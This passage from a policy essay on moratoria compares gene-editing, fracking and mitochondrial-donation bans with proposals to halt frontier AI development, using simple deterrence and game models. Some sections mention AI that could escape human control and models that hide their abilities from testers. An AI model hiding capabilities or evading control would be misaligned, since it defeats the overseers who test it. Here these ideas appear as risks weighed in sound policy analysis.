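Better detection would not have deterred He Jiankui, because he planned to announce the births and expected them to make him famous. The application to a hospital ethics committee compared the work to IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. The hospital later said that the signatures approving it were probably forged. He misjudged the penalty, *F*, because he thought he was following the rules, and a penalty does not deter people who believe they are complying. When the bioethicist Alta Charo asked him in Hong Kong whether he understood the principles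 in the 2017 report and a similar British one, he replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

He Jiankui's university dismissed him. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that a court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, since none of them was qualified as a doctor. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). China had guidelines against germline editing, but *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* points out that guidelines are harder to enforce than laws. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

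His scientific paper also remained unpublished. *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) describes this as a quandary for journals. Publishing the paper would have given him some of the credit he wanted, but refusing to publish it made it harder for other scientists to find out what had gone wrong with the editing.

### About sixty people knew

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, listed about 60 people outside the study who had known about or suspected the experiment. Some objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the 2017 report, spent at least half an hour telling He Jiankui why it was wrong, and assumed this had dissuaded him. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned that the experiment put the child's health at risk, but also wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Stephen Quake, who had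 supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, advised against it and then urged him to get proper ethical approval. When Quake heard about the pregnancy, he wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor at Rice University, was in the room when couples discussed the consent forms, though Deem's lawyers say he did not meet anyone whose embryos were edited. Williams reports in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* that Rice held an ethics investigation and Deem left the university. Stanford cleared its three researchers without publishing details.

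None of the 60 people who knew of or suspected He Jiankui's experiment is known to have alerted a regulator or the public. By the rule of three, this suggests that each had less than a 5% chance of doing so. They did not decide independently, and some had only suspicions, but their silence is still a reason not to rely on whistleblowers to enforce a moratorium. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, writes that those who later spoke about it defended their silence by pointing to uncertainty about He's intentions. It was also unclear whom an American professor should tell about an experiment in Shenzhen. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* describes a confidential way to report malpractice that the World Health Organization proposed in 2021, but the governance of germline editing is still largely voluntary.

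A moratorium might have made more difference to the people around He Jiankui than to He himself, because they had much less to gain. Charo doubted that He would have stopped "simply because our committee had advocated a moratorium", and she may be right. But Quake's advice to get ethical approval made sense only if approval could make the experiment acceptable. Under a plain prohibition, a colleague would have known that the experiment was unacceptable even with approval.

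### From a call for five years to a call for ten

In March 2019, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, asked governments to pledge voluntarily to allow no clinical use for a fixed period. The 18 signatories included Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They suggested that five years "might be appropriate", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Governments never signed such an agreement, although *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, by a medical ethicist, refers to a five-year international moratorium as if they had. The ethicist objects that overly strict conditions for future trials would stifle a science that could do a lot of good.

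Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Germline genome editing* that neither a moratorium nor ordinary law is likely to work. They prefer an "informed adaptive consensus" among the scientists and doctors who do the work, supported by indirect regulation. Involving these people is sensible, but He Jiankui's case counts against relying on consensus. In January 2017 he told a meeting in California that creating edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible", and five weeks later he applied for permission to do it.

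*Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* cites a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and others, which found relevant policy documents in 96 of 106 countries. In 75 of them, the rules prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, though five of these allowed exceptions. In the United States, Congress adds a paragraph to its spending bills every year that forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider any proposal for a clinical study with edited embryos. Such a study would need the FDA's permission, so nobody can legally begin one. No official has to judge whether editing is safe, but Congress could end the prohibition in any year by leaving the paragraph out.

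Patent holders can also enforce a norm. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses two newer and more precise editing methods. Its written licences forbid any use on the human germline, but nonprofit institutions can use the methods for internal research without one.

In May 2025, three organisations of scientists and companies that develop cell and gene therapies called for a ten-year global halt to heritable human genome editing. According to Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they wanted governments to strengthen their laws, universities and funders to deny academic and financial rewards to violators, and suppliers to restrict access to equipment and materials. Six months later, ISCT asked regulators, funders, journals and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy" to anyone working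 outside the rules, in *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Last August, Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) repeated the case for a ten-year halt.

These organisations also have a commercial reason to police the field. Their members treat patients by editing cells that do not pass changes on to children, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against all gene editing. He Jiankui had made this point in 2017, when he reminded a conference of a teenager who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999 and warned that one failure "may kill the entire field". An industry can have good reason to stop its most reckless member if it expects to share the blame.

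### New companies

None of this stopped investors from funding companies that want to edit embryos. Three such American startups became publicly known in 2025. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Bootstrap Bio ran out of money and that Manhattan Genomics closed after about four months because its founders fell out. The third, Preventive, raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. One of Manhattan's founders, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin is testing its technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

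Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States and obey the law, but Undark reports that another company, Preventive, considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Undark also reports that Max Berry, co-founder of a third company, told a 2025 meeting that somebody with enough money could probably implant edited embryos in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. If a few countries allow implantation, the norm against it elsewhere may only add the cost of travel.

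The medical gain from editing is small so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 inherited disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year would be to parents almost certain to pass a disorder to every embryo. Berry argued that germline editing is therefore "only for enhancement", and said that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. Experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, since it depends on very many genes. If they are wrong, *g* will be much larger than it was for He Jiankui, and parents as well as scientists will be tempted to edit.

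### What the norm prevented

In April 2026 the only known edited children were still the three from He Jiankui's experiment. There could be others, since a clinic that wanted money rather than fame would have no reason to announce its work. The norm failed to prevent the first births, but it probably stopped a business from growing out of them. He Jiankui had been discussing a clinic in China with John Zhang, who runs a large fertility centre in New York, and they had met officials on the island of Hainan, which planned to become a centre for medical tourism. After the outcry in 2018, Zhang said there would be no further collaboration.

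The pressure that stops scientists from breaking a norm also stops them from criticizing it. A journalist in Boston describes hearing from scientists who secretly think it is time to relax about embryo editing but are mostly too timid to say so, in an article reposted in 2026 by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group. If many scientists privately disagree with a norm, it is weaker than it looks and could collapse quickly once a few respected people speak up. Embryo editing is also improving. According to another item on the group's site, a team reported in June 2026 that it had corrected harmful gene variants in human embryos fairly efficiently. The team still wrote that clinical use "remains premature", so the norm was holding at least in print.

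### When the prize is larger than any penalty

Unlike a scientist who wants recognition, an AI company can profit from a forbidden method without publishing it, so journals have little power over it. The most a company can lose is everything it has. If it thinks that breaking a halt would make it ten times as valuable, it expects to gain nine times its present value. Even if a court dissolved the company, as Sanders and Casar's bill would allow, *g* would be nine times *F*, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 90% to deter it. Prison sentences help because executives then face a personal *F*, separate from the company's.

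For a government, the penalty may never arrive. Other countries would have to impose it, and a country that had gained a decisive lead might be too powerful to punish. Suppose that when inspectors catch a cheat, there is a probability *e* that it is already too late. Cheating then does not pay only when

*q* × (1 − *e*) > *g* / (*g* + *F*).

If *F* is four times *g* and *e* is 50%, the line rises from 20% to 40%. If *e* is 80% or more, even certain detection is not enough. Inspectors therefore need to find violations early as well as often, and stopping a dangerous project is safer than relying on punishment afterwards.

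A shared belief in the danger could lead developers to comply even when violations are hard to prove. In He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment, the children bore most of the medical risk, but an AI that escaped human control would threaten its developers too. A developer who expected to die with everyone else would gain nothing by building it first.

### The letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). In a poll, about 60% of respondents supported the pause.

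No leading company announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July, Musk announced a new AI company, which released its first model before the end of the year. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the letter asked, but for its own reasons.

The biologists who signed the 1974 letter included those best able to do the forbidden experiments, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause. The 2023 letter also gave no test for "more powerful than GPT-4" and set no penalty for ignoring it. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they kept developing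 AI. Disbelief in the danger therefore cannot fully explain why they did not pause. A developer can sincerely fear a dangerous system and still see no point in stopping alone if they think somebody else will build it regardless.

### Promises to halt

Companies have also promised to stop under conditions they wrote themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes this passage alongside later promises from OpenAI and Meta.

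In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would publicly acknowledge doing so. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what others did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would delay a model if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped on their own, the least careful ones would set the pace.

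That argument has some merit, but it also means that the promises gave way to the competition they were supposed to withstand. Detection doesn't help, because a company that rewrites its promise before the condition is met has not broken it. The company loses some goodwill but avoids a real pause, which might make it fall behind the frontier. In November, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, which is even harder for an outsider to check than a capability threshold.

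The restraint companies have shown has required little sacrifice. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait and delayed training its next model without waiting for competitors. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

### Can self-interest produce a moratorium?

The usual argument against an AI moratorium is that no country would keep it. If the United States stopped and China continued, China would win, so each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to the $53 billion that Alibaba had announced for its own path to superintelligence.

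Roussel and colleagues reply with a game between two countries, each of which either races or pauses. Racing makes a country more likely to win. A country that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, in which case both countries get −*C*. Unlike the usual argument, the game allows *C* to be larger than 1, so losing control can be worse than losing to the rival.

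Let *L* be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1,

and if the rival races, pausing is better when

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (e^(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1.

*B* is the head start from racing, which is 1.5 when the countries are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. The table gives the results when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1).

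| Stable outcome | Equal rivals | One country has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the other races | Never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

The race argument is therefore right when *C* is low, but not in general. If two equal rivals both think that losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good, a moratorium can last as long as each trusts the other to keep it. Inspections would help most in this case, because each country wants to pause if it is confident that the other has paused. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes pausing easier.

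Nobody can measure *C* or the 15% risk, and the results depend heavily on both. If racing gave the same head start but carried a 1.5% risk, a joint pause between equal rivals could last only if *C* were at least about 25, instead of 1.6. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as greater, citing the 2023 letter, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and a declaration by 28 countries. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Signing a declaration is also a much smaller commitment for a government than pausing. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

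The model also leaves out a good deal, as its authors acknowledge. The countries choose only once, while real governments could pause now and race later. The model includes only two countries, and the authors expect that more would make a pause harder to sustain. It treats each country as a single person, although an American president might care more about the next election than about the country's interests in 20 years.

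The model's most generous assumption is that two countries that pause still get superintelligence, with no risk of losing control, and that one of them still wins. But a real pause might never lead to a safe system. Suppose that the pause lasts for ever, that each country values the world as it is at *v*, and that a country racing alone would certainly win. Pausing is then better only when *C* is at least (0.85 − *v*) / 0.15. This threshold is about 2.3 for a country that puts the present world halfway between losing and winning, and about 5.7 for one that thinks a permanent pause is as bad as losing.

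## Ending a moratorium when safety cannot be measured

Countries will accept a pause more readily if they expect it to end. But if no test can show whether a system has the prohibited property, a rule that lasts "until proven safe" may last forever. A government that grows tired of the rule could also announce that the science is now good enough, and nobody would have a measurement to contradict it. Partial tests help less in ending a moratorium than in starting one, because a model's failure on a test is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

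### Earthquakes in Lancashire

Fracking releases gas from shale by pumping in fluid at a pressure high enough to crack the rock, and it can set off earthquakes. On 26 August 2019, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck near Cuadrilla's gas exploration site in Lancashire. The regulator found that nobody could accurately predict the likelihood or size of such earthquakes. In November, ministers announced a moratorium in England "until compelling new evidence is provided", according to the UK government's *Government ends support for fracking*. An election was weeks away, and PBS's *UK halts fracking ahead of election* (2019) reports that some critics called the decision a stunt. Drill or Drop (2019), a news site about onshore drilling, noted questions about what would count as "compelling evidence".

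In April 2022 the government asked the British Geological Survey to review published research on the science. Baptie, Segou and colleagues (2022), in *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic fracturing*, found that the problem of forecasting large earthquakes was still unsolved. In the United States and Canada, about 1% of fracked wells could be linked to earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, which people can generally feel, but in some areas the figure was above 30%. Britain had fracked too few wells for a valid comparison.

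When the moratorium began, England had fracked only three shale gas wells. None caused an earthquake of magnitude 3, although one came close. With so few wells, the true rate could be as high as 63% of wells at 95% confidence, and showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 wells without such an earthquake. The moratorium stopped the most direct way of gathering the evidence that could end it. Scientists could still learn in other ways, such as by using software to find small earthquakes that older methods had missed. But Baptie and colleagues warn that even the best survey data cannot reveal every fault capable of a magnitude 3 earthquake before work begins.

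On 22 September 2022, soon after Liz Truss became prime minister, the business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, published the review and lifted the moratorium. In his statement (UK Parliament, *Energy Update*, 2022), he accepted that forecasting was still a challenge and argued that Britain needed more exploratory sites to gather data. He also wrote that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, "tolerating a higher degree of risk and disturbance" was in the national interest. LSE's *Statement in response to UK government decision to lift the moratorium* objected that the decision did not seem to be based on the survey's evidence.

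Rees-Mogg's argument was coherent. Gas had become more valuable, which raised *B* in the inequality from the first section and made a higher probability of harm acceptable. But his argument made the evidence condition irrelevant, because he ended the moratorium without the evidence it required.

He promised to consider local support instead. Drill or Drop's *Tory anger at lifting fracking moratorium* (2022) reports that when an MP asked how he would measure that support, he replied that companies would have to offer packages attractive to local communities. Another MP cited government figures showing that only 17% of people supported fracking.

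On 19 October the government told its MPs to vote down a Labour motion for a ban, and the next day Truss announced her resignation. Her successor's business secretary, Grant Shapps, restored the moratorium on 27 October, five weeks after Rees-Mogg had lifted it. The science had not changed, and both ministers cited the same review. Shapps (2022) also justified the decision in a letter to MPs by saying that colleagues had made their constituents' views clear and the new administration had listened.

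Shapps also made the condition for ending the moratorium less clear. He again asked for "compelling new evidence", this time on predicting and managing earthquakes. But in *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration*, Shapps (2022) also ruled out shale extraction unless science showed "categorically" that it was safe. A good forecasting method might meet the first standard, but probably nothing could meet the second.

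The moratorium was still in place in September 2026. It covers only operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total, and companies want to frack with less fluid at three English sites. Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026) reports that an energy minister saw no clear evidence that such work causes earthquakes people can feel. An opposition MP called the threshold "an arbitrary measure of fluid used", according to the same article. Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* notes that the pause is not written into law, so a future government could easily end it.

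New legislation may soon make the evidence condition obsolete. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands* (2026), a bill introduced in November would end new licences to explore for oil and gas. The energy minister had told MPs that this would ban fracking in law. If so, new evidence about earthquakes would not be enough to allow fracking again.

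### Mitochondrial donation

Britain ended its ban on mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment, in a more orderly way. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, contain a little DNA that children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, an embryologist moves the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

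British law prohibited clinics from starting a pregnancy with such an egg or embryo. But in 2008 Parliament allowed ministers to propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, subject to approval by both houses. Laboratory research on embryos stayed legal throughout, within the 14-day limit.

The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, convened a panel of scientists that reported in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016. The panel listed critical experiments rather than asking for proof of safety. For example, researchers could compare embryos made by the technique with ordinary IVF embryos, measuring how many developed normally, whether their chromosomes were sound, and how much of the mother's mitochondrial DNA had come across with the nucleus. In 2011 the panel also wanted researchers to produce healthy macaques with one version of the technique, but it later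 dropped this requirement because macaque embryos seemed to be a poor guide to human ones. That was a reasonable scientific judgement, although an opponent could fairly have asked whether the panel would drop other requirements too. By 2014 the panel had found nothing to suggest that the techniques were unsafe, which is weaker than finding them safe.

Parliament approved the exception in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords. Researchers had not yet finished the critical experiments, so the regulator waited. In 2016 a team in Newcastle reported that most of its embryos had carried over less than 2% of the mother's mitochondrial DNA, but the mother's share rose again in one line of stem cells grown from an embryo. The panel then recommended cautious use for families who faced serious disease and had no acceptable alternative. The regulator licensed a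 clinic in Newcastle and has ruled on each patient separately.

In July 2025 Robert McFarland, Louise Hyslop and colleagues published the clinic's first results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 22 women treated, seven had given birth to eight children and another was pregnant. Six of the newborns had levels of faulty DNA 95–100% lower than their mothers' fertilised eggs, and the other two had levels 77–88% lower. The highest level in any baby's blood was about 16%, and such faults usually cause disease only at much higher levels. All eight children were developing normally, though one had needed treatment for an irregular heartbeat and high blood fat.

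Finding no mitochondrial disease in eight children is compatible with a risk as high as 31%, and the children were still very young. The DNA measurements are more reassuring than the number of healthy children, but they have limits too. In 2023, researchers reported on a related technique they had used to treat infertility in Greece. In one of the six children, 30–60% of the mitochondrial DNA at birth came from the mother, although the embryo had shown less than 1%. This did no harm because the mother's mitochondria were healthy, but it might have harmed a child in a family with mitochondrial disease.

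The panel did not need to measure safety to recommend ending the ban, because it compared the treatment with the alternatives. Parents who are likely to have a dying child may sensibly accept a risk that nobody can quantify. A mistake would harm only one child, and perhaps that child's descendants, so doctors could learn from the first eight births before attempting hundreds. Developers could not learn this way from the first superintelligence if a single mistake could kill everyone.

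### Five ways out

Different exit designs have different results if the evidence never arrives.

| Exit design | What happens without new evidence | A past example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The halt ends | The 60-day pause on bird flu research, which scientists extended to a year |
| Renewal by vote | The halt ends unless enough legislators act | The paragraph on edited embryos that Congress adds to its spending bills |
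| Evidence condition | The halt continues | English fracking |
| Stepwise loosening | The limit stays where it is | Recombinant DNA research, as containment rules gradually relaxed |
| Permanent rules | A regulator decides case by case | Mitochondrial donation, and the American gain-of-function pause in 2017 |

A fixed end date is the easiest to agree on because people know what they are giving up. But the danger may remain after that date, and a company can keep its team together and wait. Renewal by vote forces supporters to defend the halt regularly, so researchers are less likely to be bound by a rule everyone has forgotten. It also makes a long halt harder to sustain. If each yearly vote has a 90% chance of succeeding, the halt has only a 35% chance of surviving ten votes.

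Requiring evidence before lifting a moratorium avoids both problems, but the moratorium may continue even after scientists provide that evidence. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and to reconsider by 1990. Its scientists then developed a cautious way to set catch limits despite uncertainty about the number of whales. The head of the scientific committee resigned in 1993 because the commission would not adopt the method. The commission accepted it a year later but has never used it to allow commercial catches. Lifting the moratorium takes a three-quarters majority, and many member countries now oppose whaling however many whales there are, perhaps rightly, so better measurement could not answer their objection.

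Drafters can also combine these designs, as Parliament did with mitochondrial donation. It kept the ban as the default, used experiments to inform a vote, and replaced the ban with licensing. No single report or vote was enough to allow the first treatment.

### How long a test might take

Suppose that researchers have a chance *r* of finding a valid safety test each year. The chance that they have found one after *t* years is

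1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Yearly chance of finding a test | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If researchers have a 10% chance each year of developing a test for safety, a five-year moratorium would probably end without one, and a ten-year moratorium would end without one about a third of the time. Doubling the yearly chance, perhaps by funding more research, would help slightly more than extending a five-year moratorium to ten years.

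Political support for a moratorium might run out before researchers develop a test. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that they develop one and, if they don't, a 10% chance that the moratorium collapses. The test then comes first about 53% of the time. If the yearly chance of a test is only 3%, that falls to about 24%.

Such a test may also not exist. If people think there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, and a 10% chance each year of finding it if it does, the chance of having a test after ten years is 46%, compared with 65% if a test were certain to exist. After ten years of failure, they should put the chance that no test exists at about 55%. They would then have less reason to wait for one, though the danger could be as great as ever. At that point, a government would have to choose between banning the research permanently and accepting a risk it could not measure.

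### Consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter, *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Neither condition requires a test that measures safety. Britain ended its ban on mitochondrial donation in a similar way, with a panel of scientists assessing safety and Parliament giving approval on the public's behalf.

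That panel had finished experiments to judge and a regulator to report to. Nobody has decided whose views would count towards a consensus on superintelligence, or who would declare that one had been reached. Employees of AI companies know the most about frontier models but have the most to gain from a favourable answer. Researchers today are far from agreement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

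Even if most experts agree that the research is safe, the risk might still be too high to end a moratorium. Suppose that 90% of experts see no danger and the other 10% put the chance of extinction at 10%. The average estimate is 1%, and at that level an official who thinks the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit should not allow the research. Without a test, the majority could not prove the minority wrong.

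Public support is easier to measure than safety, because pollsters can ask people about it. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. But poll results depend on the question asked, and companies can try to buy support, as Rees-Mogg expected gas companies to do. Public support is not evidence of safety, but it is still a useful second condition for ending a moratorium, because it stops a small group of experts from accepting a risk on everyone else's behalf.

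### The draft treaty's exit

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has no end date, but they suggest conditions for lifting its restrictions, including an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power.

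These conditions appear only in the treaty's explanation, not in its articles. Under the articles, countries would hold a review conference every three years, and the executive council, initially the United States and China, could amend the agreement only by consensus. Either country could therefore keep the halt in place even if the other thought scientists had met every condition. This protects the halt from a sudden change of government in one country, a protection English fracking policy lacked, but it also lets a country that benefits from the halt prolong it.

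A record of success is a better condition for ending the halt than "proven safe", because people can check whether researchers solved the problems they set out to solve. But during the halt, researchers would mostly be working on models no stronger than today's, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder problems to appear only in more capable systems. Ten years of success with weak models might be as poor a guide to superintelligence as the embryo's DNA was to the Greek child's.

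### Raising the limit in steps

Governments could instead raise a compute cap gradually and study the new models before each increase. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take three tenfold steps or seven threefold ones. With a year of testing at each step, the threefold route would take seven years.

Small steps help only if warning signs appear before a disaster. Suppose testers would notice such signs 80% of the time in a model one step short of disaster. Moving in steps would then prevent four out of five disasters, while a single jump to 10²⁷ might skip the model that would have shown the signs. If a model can hide its abilities, or if the danger appears suddenly, the steps mostly add delay.

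The draft treaty partly provides for this. Its technical body could test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds. Officials would need to decide in advance which results would stop the next increase, because after several uneventful increases they would be under strong pressure to approve another.

### Research that has to stay legal

A moratorium with an evidence condition must let people gather that evidence. For AI, this means at least studying existing models, developing better tests, and training models with deliberately hidden abilities to see whether the tests find those abilities. The draft would permit much of this, and MIRI's *Summary* notes that officials could authorise some specialised training runs for narrow safety purposes.

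Existing models might also speed up the search by doing safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on this, because early systems may be unable to solve the hardest problems or too untrustworthy to try. But people could check a proposed test more easily than a finished superintelligence, so this research seems worth allowing under close supervision.

Checking a test on models more capable than today's is the hardest case, because the moratorium forbids training them. Without that check, researchers would be relying on the test outside the conditions it was developed for, like the seismologists who applied a formula from Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan. A single internationally monitored project could train such a model and check the test for everyone, much as a few closely watched test wells could have produced data on English earthquakes. The project would still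 carry some of the risk that the moratorium was meant to prevent, so it makes sense only if testers expect to learn a lot from a small increase in capability.

A research exemption can also be broad enough to defeat a moratorium. The whaling treaty lets countries kill whales for science, and Japan killed about 3,600 minke whales under one Antarctic programme that began in 2005. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme was not for purposes of scientific research, partly because its scale was not reasonable for its stated aims. Inspectors could judge an AI project's scale in the same way. If a team requests 10²⁵ FLOP to check a test that needs only 10²², its main aim is probably to obtain the model rather than to check the test.

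### The jump after a halt

A halt might make resuming large training runs more dangerous. If chips and ideas accumulate while those runs are illegal, the first developer to resume could make several years of progress at once. The AI researcher Nora Belrose raised this objection in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*.

Suppose that during a moratorium the stock of chips doubles each year, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years, developers would have 32 times as many chips, and each chip would achieve 243 times as much, so the largest possible training run would be almost 7,800 times as effective. Developers might have reached the same point without a moratorium, but people would have seen the models in between.

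The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. The draft would restrict research into training methods and chip design, and would let officials limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. If the stock of chips then grew by 10% a year and efficiency by 20%, the jump after five years would be about fourfold. A halt on large training runs alone, like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, would do much less to prevent a jump. The jump could still be smaller than expected, because companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, and ideas that nobody has tried at scale often fail.

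Raising the cap in steps would spread out any remaining jump, but only if governments could still enforce the cap. The objection is therefore strongest against halts that end on a fixed date or collapse. When the nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961, the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history within two months.

Scher and colleagues also try to prepare for a collapse. A country leaving their proposed agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A country leaving in order to race would be unlikely to do this willingly. The other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
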